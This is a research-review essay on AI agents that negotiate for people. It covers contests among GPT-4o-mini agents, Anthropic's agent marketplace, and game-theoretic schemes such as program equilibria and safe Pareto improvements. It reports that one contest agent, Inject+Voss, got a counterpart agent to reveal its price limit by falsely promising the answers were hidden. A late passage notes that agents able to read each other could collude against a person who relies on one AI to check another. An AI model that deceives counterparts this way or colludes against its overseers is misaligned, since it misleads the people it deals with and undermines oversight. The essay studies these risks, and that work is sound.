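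Colleagues who will see each other at work the next day have a reason to be mild, so a contest offers a better chance of seeing people try to win. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran one in which participants from around the world wrote instructions for agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The latest count, in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, is 286 participants and 182,812 negotiations, but the detailed results come from the 2025 version of the paper, which covers 278 participants and 180,098 negotiations.

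In the preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated over a used table. The entrants then saw their agents' results, and revised and tested their instructions. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated over a used chair, a job contract and a rental contract. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, such as buyer and seller of the chair. The organisers scored agents on how much they gained, how much the two sides gained together, the impression they left on the other side and how quickly they finished.

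Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests, for instance by opening with a demanding offer). One of the researchers rated a fifth of the instructions by hand, and these ratings agreed well with the model's.

Many entrants assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article on the contest. Consistent with this, the instructions written by the 157 people who entered both rounds became less warm and more dominant on average. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may explain the shift.

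The shift is the most direct evidence in these studies that people get tougher when results matter, but it has other possible explanations. The final round added new kinds of negotiation, which gave entrants another reason to rewrite their instructions. Advice on using alternatives or answering a counteroffer also counts as dominance, so more thorough instructions can score higher on dominance without asking for anything unreasonable.

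Sometimes an agent sets a tough limit that its user didn't specify. The overall winner, NegoMate, had instructions to prepare thoroughly before each negotiation and write down a bottom line. In one published example, it was selling the chair, which a store would have bought for $40. It set its bottom line at $100, a number its designer had not given it, and sold the chair for that price. This is close to the loyal agent in Dube's theory, which works out a profitable limit on its own.

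People also differ a lot in what they get from their agents. In *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026), people wrote instructions for buyers' and sellers' agents, and the outcomes were, if anything, more spread out than when people bargained with each other directly in the same setting.

The researchers also matched agents with different counterparts, which let them separate the effect of the person who wrote an agent's instructions from the effect of its opponent. The writer affected results as much as the information and code that the agents shared, and often more. The writers' gender and personality helped to predict outcomes even though the agents knew neither, and some of these patterns were the reverse of those in human bargaining.

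We would expect greater spread if individual choice lets through the extreme preferences that a majority vote would remove, but differences in skill would also produce it. *Agentic Interactions* reports large variation in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what its user wants. A seller can end up with an agent that refuses good offers either by choosing to be tough or by instructing it badly.

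The 243 participants in *Choose Your Agent* preferred an adviser to a delegate that would decide for them. In Anthropic's market everyone had a delegate, so its results leave out people who would have refused one.

### Did aggressive instructions earn more?

Anthropic ran its market four times in parallel with the same people, items and instructions. Only one run led to real exchanges, and the employees learned which one at the end. In that run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Across the four runs, the items that aggressive sellers sold went for about $6 more than other sellers' items. Adjusting for their higher asking prices reduced the difference to about $1, which was not statistically significant. Their items were 5 percentage points more likely to sell, which was also not significant. Aggressive buyers paid about 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference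 that chance could easily produce.

Adjusting for the asking price narrows the finding. A seller who wants a tough agent can tell it to be tough or set a high asking price, and the adjustment leaves only the effect of the words. The experiment therefore suggests that telling an agent to "negotiate hard" adds little once the asking price is set. It does not show whether a higher asking price would have paid off, because nobody sold the same item with two different asking prices.

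The results are also imprecise. The reported significance levels imply that aggressive buyers could have paid anywhere from about $3 less to about $4 more per item, and that aggression could have made sellers anywhere from 8 percentage points less likely to 18 points more likely to make a sale. The study had 69 volunteers, most of whom probably wanted to stay on good terms, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from aggression.

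The contest had far more data. The next table uses the estimates of Vaccaro and colleagues to show the effect of instructions that score 50 points higher on one quality and the same on the other. An agent that fails to reach a deal gets nothing in the negotiations over the table or the chair, and 500 points in those over either contract.

| What the agents negotiated | Average result per agent | Warmer, all talks | More dominant, all talks | Warmer, completed deals only | More dominant, completed deals only |
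|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table (preliminary round) | $37.34 | +$6 | no clear effect | −$6 | no clear effect |
| Used chair | $27.64 | +$3 | +$3 | no clear effect | +$4 |
| Job contract | 1,634 points | +112 | no clear effect | −33 | +28 |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +226 | no clear effect | −90 | no clear effect |

Warm agents reached more deals in all four negotiations, and this more than made up for any worse terms. Dominance improved the terms of completed deals for the chair and the job contract. With failed talks included, dominance improved results only for the chair, by about 11 per cent of the average result.

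Warmth also increased the two sides' combined gains, by about 340 points per pair on the job contract and 520 on the rental contract, because warm agents closed more deals. Among completed contracts, warmth made no clear difference to the total, and dominance reduced it very slightly.

A warm agent may close difficult deals that a cold one would have lost, and those deals may have worse terms whichever agent negotiates them. So part of warm agents' apparent disadvantage in completed deals may come from these extra deals, rather than from giving more away in deals they would have made anyway.

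Warmth paid in the first round because warmer agents closed deals that colder agents failed to make, yet entrants then made their instructions less warm. They may have looked mainly at the deals their agents closed, where warmth seemed to cost $6 per deal, and overlooked the deals that colder agents lost. The study did not test this explanation.

### Coldness, high demands and lost deals

In the final round, between 31 and 37 per cent of talks ended without a deal, depending on what the agents were negotiating. In the chair negotiation, the seller could sell to a store for $40 and the buyer could get a similar chair for $120, so each failed negotiation lost them a combined $80 in possible gains. By the paper's averages, failed talks lost the agents roughly a quarter to a third of their possible gains in the three negotiations.

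Walsh reports that aggressive agents were more likely to end in an impasse. In the 2025 paper, agents with low warmth made fewer deals in all four negotiations, while dominance had no significant effect on the number of deals in any of them. An agent could apparently press its own case without losing deals, as long as it was warm.

Four of the published chair negotiations show the difference. The researchers chose them as illustrations, so they are not typical results.

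| Seller's agent | Warmth | Dominance | Outcome | Seller's gain over the store's $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Nice Guy | 95 | 20 | sold for $80 | $40 |
| Therapist 2.0 | 95 | 85 | sold for $126 with a cushion | $86, less the cushion |
| The Art of the Deal | 0 | 100 | refused $120, no deal | $0 |
| Loser | 0 | 0 | insisted on $200, no deal | $0 |

An AI negotiator called The Art of the Deal was told to lie, threaten and never settle. It turned down a buyer's offer of $120 for a chair and held out for $140, although the buyer could get a similar chair for $120. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, so it also struggled to claim value. Another agent, Therapist 2.0, was told to build rapport above all, but also to open with an extreme price and ignore the other side's first offer. Its buyer paid $6 more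 than the store charged.

The agent called Loser shows a weakness in the dominance score, which measures the wording of an agent's instructions and not the limit the agent holds. Loser's instructions, "Be the worst negotiator possible", scored 0 for dominance, yet it insisted on $200, the most stubborn demand of the four. Dominance had no clear effect on the number of deals, but a higher limit could still reduce it. The price example is a better guide to the effect of limits, since a seller's limit above the buyer's always prevents a deal, however politely the agent explains it.

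Inject+Voss came second in value claimed, mostly by finding out the other side's limit. It asked its counterpart for three offers, ending with the best and final one, and assured it that the answers "will not be visible to me". In the published example, a buyer's agent revealed that it would go up to $120, and the seller took the $120. A buyer who had set an aggressive limit of $80 might have lost less to this trick, because the agent would have had only $80 to reveal. An aggressive limit can therefore protect a principal whose agent reveals it, even if it does not influence the counterpart. The tactic also left Inject+Voss in the bottom 12 per cent for the impression it made, which would matter if the two sides had to deal with each other again.

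These results come from one small model, which the organisers told to behave as if it had never learned anything about negotiation, so that it would rely on the entrants' instructions. Outside the contest, an agent's training has more influence. Each pair negotiated only once in each role, so an agent could not build a reputation for holding out or suffer later for being rude. The two scores together explain about 1 per cent or less of the variation in what agents earned.

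Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other is cold. The chair's buyer could go to the store instead, but a passenger who is owed a refund can get it only from the airline, so an airline's agent that is both cold and demanding may lose few deals.

### Numbers, words and models

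*When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports the strongest effect of a setting, in an experiment where the researchers chose the settings themselves. A buyer and a seller bargain over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knows how strong demand is. The researchers ran 9,840 of these negotiations between agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and revises those beliefs sensibly as offers arrive.

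The patience written into the agents' instructions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation the design produced in how the two sides divided the gains. Model strength, the buyer's type and who made the opening offer together accounted for the other 10 per cent.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's market, where aggressive instructions made no measurable difference, but the two setups differed in two ways. An employee's instruction to "negotiate hard" affects an agent's tone, whereas patience was a number in the payoff formula that both agents knew. A counterpart that knows the other side's patience can work out what to concede, but it can infer much less from tone. The researchers also chose widely spaced patience values to produce an effect, whereas the employees chose instructions that suited them.

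The way instructions were collected may help explain a second disagreement. Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with the work of Imas, Lee and Misra, in which it mattered a great deal who wrote the instructions. In Anthropic's market, Claude ran the same kind of short interview with everyone, which may have smoothed out some of the differences between people. In the other experiment, people wrote the instructions themselves. If that is the reason, a provider that turns users' wishes into prompts would make toughness vary less, even if its users disagreed as much as ever. Nobody has tested this directly.

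In the supply-chain experiment, holding out reduced gains mainly through delay. Agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations, but they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Depending on the patience setting, that delay used up between 21 and 34 per cent of the gains the two sides could have made. In the contest, by contrast, agents knew they could walk away, and many entrants had told them to push. A principal who counts only closed deals would miss the gains lost to stalling.

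The model affects the result even when the user's instructions stay the same. In two of Anthropic's four runs, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average price. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. This comparison is more reliable than the one between aggressive and friendly employees, because the models were assigned at random and employees chose which of those to be.

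The stronger model may have done better partly by bargaining harder. When selling a lab-grown ruby, an Opus agent asked for $60 and competing buyers took the price up to $65, while a Haiku agent asked for $40 and settled for $35. Both agents worked for the same person with the same instructions, so the user did not cause the difference in opening prices.

More capable models are not always tougher negotiators. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that the split of the gains between buyer and seller depended on which company had made the model. When both agents ran on the same model, buyers got 70 per cent of the gains on average with Alibaba's Qwen models, 50 per cent with Google's and 40 per cent with OpenAI's. Qwen's strongest model kept only 27 per cent when it sold to other companies' models, so a seller who chose it for its capability would have got a soft negotiator by accident.

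The least capable models in the study accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the strongest. *The Automated but Risky Game*, a study of consumer markets described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), also found that AI agents differed widely in negotiating skill. A user whose agent sometimes accepts a losing deal has more to gain from a program that checks each deal against the user's true limit than from setting a tougher limit, which the agent may ignore.

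Users may not find out which settings get them worse deals. Twenty-eight of Anthropic's participants had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run, a split that chance could produce. They rated the fairness of individual deals almost the same, 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 is the middle. Users would probably also fail to notice a limit set too high or too low, because they see the price they got but not the price another setting would have brought. Firms that compare thousands of deals can find out which settings pay, so they are more likely than individuals to adopt them.

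### What the experiments leave open

None of these studies shows whether people distort an AI's settings to change how the counterpart behaves. An Anthropic employee who asked a high price may have valued the item highly, expected Claude to be too soft, or hoped to pull the buyers' offers up. The contest entrants had no items of their own, so they had no true limits to distort. They also had to write instructions that would work for either side of any negotiation, so they could not have set a sensible price floor in advance. Because the organisers scored the impression an agent left on the other side, entrants had a reason to be milder than someone who cared only about the price.

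*Agentic Interactions* comes closer, because its participants wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them. The results depended on who wrote the instructions, but that does not explain why people wrote what they did. In the supply-chain study, the researchers chose the patience figures, so it measures what distorting them would earn but not who would choose to do so.

An experiment could answer the question with the one-offer game, played for 100 points that the experimenter later pays out in money.

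1. **Practice.** Each seller first sees in trial runs that the agent follows its limit exactly, which rules out corrective exaggeration. Sellers enter the limit as a number and give no other instructions, so tone cannot affect the result.
2. **A sealed offer.** Each seller sets a limit for an offer that a buyer has already made and sealed. The limit cannot change the offer, so a seller who wants only money sets 0. A higher number shows a dislike of low offers or a misunderstanding of the game.
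3. **A live offer.** Each seller then sets a limit for a buyer who has yet to make an offer. Half the buyers see the limit before they make it. In each half, half the sellers have a locked limit, while the others can change theirs after they see the offer and before the agent replies. Both sides know the rules.
4. **A shared limit.** Sellers also join groups of five, and each member submits a limit for all five sales. The middle number becomes the group's limit, as it would under majority voting. A coin toss decides whether the agents use the individual limits or the shared one, so sellers have a reason to take both answers seriously.

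Like the fixed offer in the earlier design, the sealed offer is a way to distinguish correction from strategy. A seller who sets toughness at 20 against the sealed offer and at 45 against a live buyer who will see the limit is adding 25 points to influence the buyer.

If both sides care only about money, the four versions of the third step should come out as follows.

| | Limit locked | Seller can change the limit after the offer |
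|---|---|---|
| Buyer sees the limit | A high limit pays, up to what buyers will accept | Buyers ignore the limit and offer 1 |
| Buyer does not see the limit | A high limit pays only if buyers already expect one | Buyers offer 1 |

Results that depart from this table could be informative. If sellers set high limits that buyers cannot see, they either overestimate what a hidden limit can do or believe that buyers already expect toughness. Asking sellers what offer they expect would distinguish these explanations. If visible limits still raise offers when the seller can change them, buyers may doubt that the seller will bother to give in, or may feel that a stated limit deserves some respect.

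The group stage compares one person's choice with a majority's. The majority's choice should cause fewer impasses if most members are moderate. A seller who submits 90 to the group takes less risk than one who sets 90 alone, because the 90 rarely becomes the group's limit. If people submit higher numbers to the group than they set for themselves, they are behaving like voters who back a hard-liner because they like how the hard-liner sounds.

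The experimenter would ask each buyer in the visible version to write down, in advance, an offer for every possible limit. This would show what each limit earns, even if no seller chose it. If nine buyers in ten would meet a limit of 40 but only half would meet a limit of 60, the first earns the seller 36 points on average and the second earns 30. The experimenter could then compare the limits people set with the ones that would have earned the most, and see whether sellers are too tough, too mild or about right.

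The experiment would need a larger sample than Anthropic's. If sellers' limits have a standard deviation of 25 points, it would need about 100 sellers in each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two versions. The four versions would need about 400 sellers in total, plus the buyers.

The buyers should be people at first because, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues found, language models can know the other side's limit and still use it poorly. A second round with AI buyers would then show how much of a tough setting's value remains when the buyer is software. That round would need repeating as models improve, because it would be more worthwhile to set a visible limit if buyers' agents learned to use it.

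## Can the two sides' settings be tied together so that toughness does not pay?

A lock can make one side's tough limit believable, but it makes things worse when both sides lock incompatible limits. Software also allows a setting that depends on the other side's setting. A program can do this if it can read the other side's program, but voters can't cast a ballot for "the hard-liner if our neighbours elect one, otherwise the moderate".

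The trading example from the section on changeable settings shows what such a rule could achieve. These are the average gains from one deal, counting the talks that fail when both sides are tough:

| | Buyer faithful | Buyer tough |
|---|---|---|
| Seller faithful | seller 50, buyer 50 | seller 30, buyer 70 |
| Seller tough | seller 70, buyer 30 | seller 35, buyer 35 |

In a single deal, the seller and the buyer each do better by being tough, whatever the other does, so both end up with 35 when they could have had 50. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

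### Contracts that both sides can see

Visible contracts can remove the dilemma even without software. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) studies games in which each player sends a delegate and everyone knows the delegates' contracts. It shows that for any Pareto optimal outcome (one where no player could do better without another doing worse), suitable contracts can make that outcome the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

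As a rough illustration, suppose each delegate earns a bonus for matching the other side, by being faithful to a faithful delegate and tough to a tough one. Two such delegates can settle on faithful limits, which gives their principals 50 each. If the buyer instead sends a delegate who is always tough, the seller's delegate sees that contract and turns tough too, so the buyer gets 35 instead of 50. Under these simple contracts, both delegates can still be tough together, which the contracts in the theorem rule out.

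The theorem needs contracts that everyone knows, and it doesn't predict which of the many efficient outcomes the principals would choose.

### Why better agents do not solve the problem

Agents can't escape the dilemma through loyalty and skill alone. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates two ways in which delegation can fail. An agent may not do what its principal wants (a failure of control), or the agents may not work well together (a failure of cooperation).

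In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car that has it to itself and 3 to a car that shares it. The beach road is worth 2 alone and 0 shared. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If one took the beach road, they would get 6 and 2, an average of 4. So even if each car's payoffs match its passenger's exactly, and each car serves its passenger perfectly, the passengers are worse off on average than if one car had taken the beach road.

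The loss can be far larger. Sourbut and colleagues prove that two perfectly loyal and capable agents, with two actions each, can have a single Nash equilibrium that wastes almost everything at stake. Suppose two mild agents get 99 each, two tough ones get 1 each, and a tough agent facing a mild one gets 100 and leaves the other with 0. The only equilibrium is for both to be tough, which gives each side 1.

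The paper's model takes the agents' preferences as given and leaves out how principals respond to each other's choice of agent, so it can't be used to predict how tough users will make their agents. Loyal agents may lack what the paper calls collective capability, which is the agents' success in overcoming their selfish incentives by any means, including commitments.

### Programs that read each other

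Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proposed such a means. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his model, each player submits a program to a shared computer, and each program can compare the other's text with its own. In the price example, both principals could submit this rule:

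*If the other program is identical to this one, use the faithful limit. Otherwise, use the tough limit.*

If both sides submit this program, the texts match and each gets 50. If the buyer submits anything else, the texts differ and the seller's program turns tough, so the buyer gets at most 35. The seller faces the same choice, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. It works in a single meeting because each program reacts to the other's text before either side acts.

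The same method can also support unequal results. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing their actions separately, at random if they like, provided each gets at least the amount the others cannot stop it from getting, which is 35 here. So the two sides could share a program that makes the seller's agent tough half the time and the buyer's agent always faithful, and that responds to any other program by being tough. The seller would average 60 and the buyer 40, and the buyer would still do worse by submitting a different program. Tying the settings together removes the gain from departing from an agreed program, but a principal can still bargain hard over which program to agree on.

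Matching texts is also fragile. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), a program of this kind defects against a copy of itself that differs only by an irrelevant comment in the code. Two firms that write the same rule in different words would both turn tough and get 35.

In later work, programs check each other's behaviour instead of comparing texts. One program cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of this program cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each copy's cooperation depends on the other's (explained in Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*).

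*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes another program, which cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and does whatever the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates it in turn, and so on until a simulated copy cooperates outright and the chain ends. If the probability of cooperating outright is 5 per cent, this takes 20 steps on average. A buyer who is always tough against a seller with this program gets 70 in one case out of 20 and 35 in the rest, or 36.75 on average, which is well below 50.

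These results concern short programs. It would be much harder to prove anything about an agent built on a language model, and one simulated conversation may not go the same way as the real one. Agents may also know only part of each other's design, such as which family of models the other belongs to. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's full text. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, which used formal programs rather than language models, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation when higher-earning programs became more common over time.

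Even perfect transparency about programs does not reveal what the principals want. The buyer's program can check that the seller's program has a limit of 40, but not whether the seller would accept less. If the buyer's program treats 40 as tough, it punishes a seller who needs 40. If it accepts 40 as the seller's true limit, a seller who would take anything above 0 can claim to need 40. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes found in 2012 that players with different private information may submit the same commitment to reveal less.

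### Contracts that refer to other contracts

People tied their commitments together long before they had programs to do it. For example, a shop promises to match a competitor's price, and a country offers low tariffs to countries that lower theirs in return. Elected governments can therefore link their policies, but they have to negotiate a treaty first.

Szentes (2015), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, analysed contracts that can depend on other contracts. If one firm's contract depends on a rival's, and the rival's depends on the first firm's, the references could go on forever. He avoided this with contracts that refer to themselves, such as "charge the high price if the other firm offers this same contract".

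In his example, two firms sell similar goods that cost nothing to make. Their only customer values the favourite firm's good at 9 and the other's at 8.50, and each firm is equally likely to be the favourite. If both firms charge 9, the customer buys from the favourite, and each firm earns 4.50 on average. Without linked contracts, either firm could charge just under 8.50 and win the customer for certain, so the high prices would not last.

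Suppose each firm's contract sets a price of 9 if the other firm offers the same contract, and a price of 0 if it does not. A firm that offers anything else then competes against a price of 0. It can charge at most 0.50, and only a customer who prefers its good will buy, so it earns 0.25 on average. Both firms therefore keep charging 9, and the customer gains nothing from the competition between them.

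The rule that made the buyer and seller cooperate also lets rival sellers collude against a customer. A buyer and a seller who stop being tough share the extra gains from their own deal, but rival sellers who tie their limits together gain at the expense of a customer outside the arrangement. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that promises to match competitors' prices can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice, whatever the others do.

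Szentes cites a 1991 study by Hess and Gerstner, which found that the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie's promise to match prices led it and its rival Food Lion to coordinate prices in North Carolina, and left shoppers worse off. Most studies of promises to beat a rival's price find no such effect. Szentes concludes that the law should forbid contracts that depend on other contracts, because they foster collusion even though they don't always lead to it. A ban that broad would also stop a buyer's agent and a seller's agent from agreeing that both will be faithful, so a rule for AI negotiators might do better to target links between rivals.

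Duclaux and colleagues worry about a different outsider, the person who relies on one AI agent to check another. Some methods for supervising AI systems work this way, and they fail if the agents cooperate against that person. The transparency that helps two negotiators would then help the agents cooperate against the person they are meant to serve.

### Making a clash cheaper without choosing a winner

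The principals may also disagree about what would happen without an agreement. If each expects the other's delegate to give way, neither will accept an even split. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) address this problem by changing both delegates' instructions together, so that no principal ends up worse off, whatever the delegates would have done, and at least one gains in some case. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

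*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can dare or swerve. For negotiators, daring means holding out and swerving means giving way.

| What the delegates choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
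| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The second player can also concede, in which case the first player gets 8 and the second gets nothing, whatever the first player does. No sensible delegate would concede, since swerving always gives the second player more. But the combined payoff of 8 is the highest of any outcome, and the principals can use that.

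1. The delegates play a symbolic version of the game, in which their choices have no direct effect.
2. The principals have promised in advance to turn each symbolic result into real actions and payments. If the first delegate dares and the second swerves, the second side really concedes and the first pays it 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3.
3. If both delegates dare, the principals draw lots. They really crash 5 times in 12 and both swerve otherwise, for an average of −2 each.

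Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the delegates face the same trade-offs as before. In both versions, a delegate that maximizes its average payoff dares if the chance that the other will dare is below 1 in 6.

Making only the crash less harmful could backfire. If the principals raised the crash payoff from −9 to −2 and changed nothing else, daring would be the better choice whenever the chance of meeting another daring delegate was below 2 in 5, so delegates would take more risks. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each side would average 2.2, down from 2.7 in the original game. The safe version gives each side 3.8.

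The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Delegates never choose an action that is always worse than another.
- They play two games with the same structure in the same way, even if the labels and numbers differ.
- The principals can bind themselves to the real actions and payments.

The second assumption is doubtful for language models, because final prices in the study by Cosentino and colleagues tended to follow the first price mentioned. A model could therefore play the symbolic game differently just because its numbers differ, and one side might lose.

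If the players have no spare action, such as conceding, and every outcome except the crash has the same total, payments between them can't produce a safe improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. Whenever both delegates dare, the principals swerve instead and pay the outsider the 24 they have saved, so each still ends up with −9. The outsider buys this claim in advance. If each delegate dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the claim is worth 0.67. The principals keep that money whatever happens. They must not commit to any strategy before selling the claim, because a tougher stance would make a clash more likely and raise the claim's price.

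To see how often safe improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Payments between the players made improvements more common and larger, but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which one to adopt. Random payoffs are a weak guide to real negotiations, and the experiment did not include actual agents. Oesterheld and Conitzer had found that, under some assumptions, finding an improvement is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case, but the newer methods with payments are efficient to compute.

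*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) instead uses programs that renegotiate. If the default programs would clash and both contain a suitable renegotiation rule, they move to an outcome better for both sides. In the price example, limits of 70 and 60 could lead to a fallback price instead of no deal. But a seller who expects a good fallback has less to fear from an impasse and may set a higher limit, much like the drivers after the crash became less harmful.

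A safe improvement limits the damage from aggressive settings without making anyone less aggressive, because it preserves whatever the delegates would have done. Readable programs, like provable limits, could even encourage aggression by making it more credible, as Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out, although they could also help agents verify cooperative commitments.

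### Restricting or steering the choice of agents

A platform that hosts the negotiation could change the game between principals without requiring the agents to read each other. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue for this in a 2026 position paper, *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. In their contract example, each side chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one, and the second side can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices.

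| First side | Second side | First side gets | Second side gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | Cheap model with tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Expensive model | Expensive model, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap model | Cheap model, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

The top row is the only Nash equilibrium. Both sides would prefer the middle row, but from there each would gain by changing its own agent. If the platform bans the tool, the bottom row becomes the equilibrium and the total rises to 8.47.

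The tool resembles an aggressive setting. It costs 0.91 to run and adds only 0.24 to the contract's value, but it raises the second side's share by about 8 percentage points. The second side gains 0.05 by using it, and the first side loses 0.72. The ban therefore makes the second side slightly worse off, but both sides would gain if the first paid the second 0.10 to accept it.

A platform can also promise payments that it never has to make. In another of their examples, two agents need the same communication format, but each side prefers a different one. The platform promises a large bonus to a side that uses the recommended format if the other does not. Each side then does best by following the recommendation whatever the other does, so both follow it and nobody collects the bonus. The platform could toss a coin to choose which format to recommend, so that neither side is favored.

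Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested their ideas on data from simulated bargaining between 13 language models, the same data that Shapira and colleagues used for the unused-model effect. With no intervention, the only equilibrium is for one side to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their combined payoff is about 0.073.

Limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models other than the older Gemini 1.5 Flash raised the combined payoff by about 11 per cent. If Gemini 1.5 Flash was also allowed, there was another equilibrium in which both sides chose it and did worse than with no restriction. In a second scheme, the platform recommended a pair of models and gave both sides vouchers if they both followed the recommendation. This raised the combined payoff by about 30 per cent, or about 20 per cent after subtracting the cost of the vouchers.

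These gains depend on the same older models and uncertain averages as that effect, and no platform has tried the schemes on real users. The schemes also depend heavily on knowing the payoffs. In the Gemini result, leaving one model on the list would have turned a gain into a possible loss. A platform that sells models also has a commercial reason to restrict users to its own, whether or not that helps them.

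### Cheating, refusing and being left out

Any link between settings has to apply to the agents that actually negotiate. Tennenholtz's shared computer ensures this by reading both programs itself, but ordinary users would need the kind of proof or lock discussed earlier.

Checking the settings afterwards may be easier. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) builds safe Pareto improvements from promises whose breach the other side can detect later. In the price example, a seller who promises a faithful limit and secretly uses 40 gains 20. If inspections catch half of these breaches, a penalty above 40 makes cheating unprofitable. Someone would still have to keep reliable records of which settings were used and be able to collect the penalty.

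A principal can also refuse to take part. In Celik and Peters's *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, if the reciprocal contracts don't all agree with one another, they are void and each player can do whatever it likes. A principal has no reason to refuse in the prisoner's dilemma, where refusing leaves it with 35 instead of 50, but a side that does better without the agreement, like the one with the market-price tool, does have reason to refuse. An agreement that needs everyone's consent therefore has to compensate such a side, or a platform has to impose the rule.

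Many people won't be able to link their agent's settings to the other side's, even if they want to. A passenger seeking a refund may have an agent that the airline's system cannot read. The airline's agent could be faithful to agents that match its own program and tough to all others. If the passenger's agent is faithful, toughness gets the airline 70 instead of 50. Linked settings could therefore make large firms gentler with one another while individuals with ordinary agents still face tough ones.
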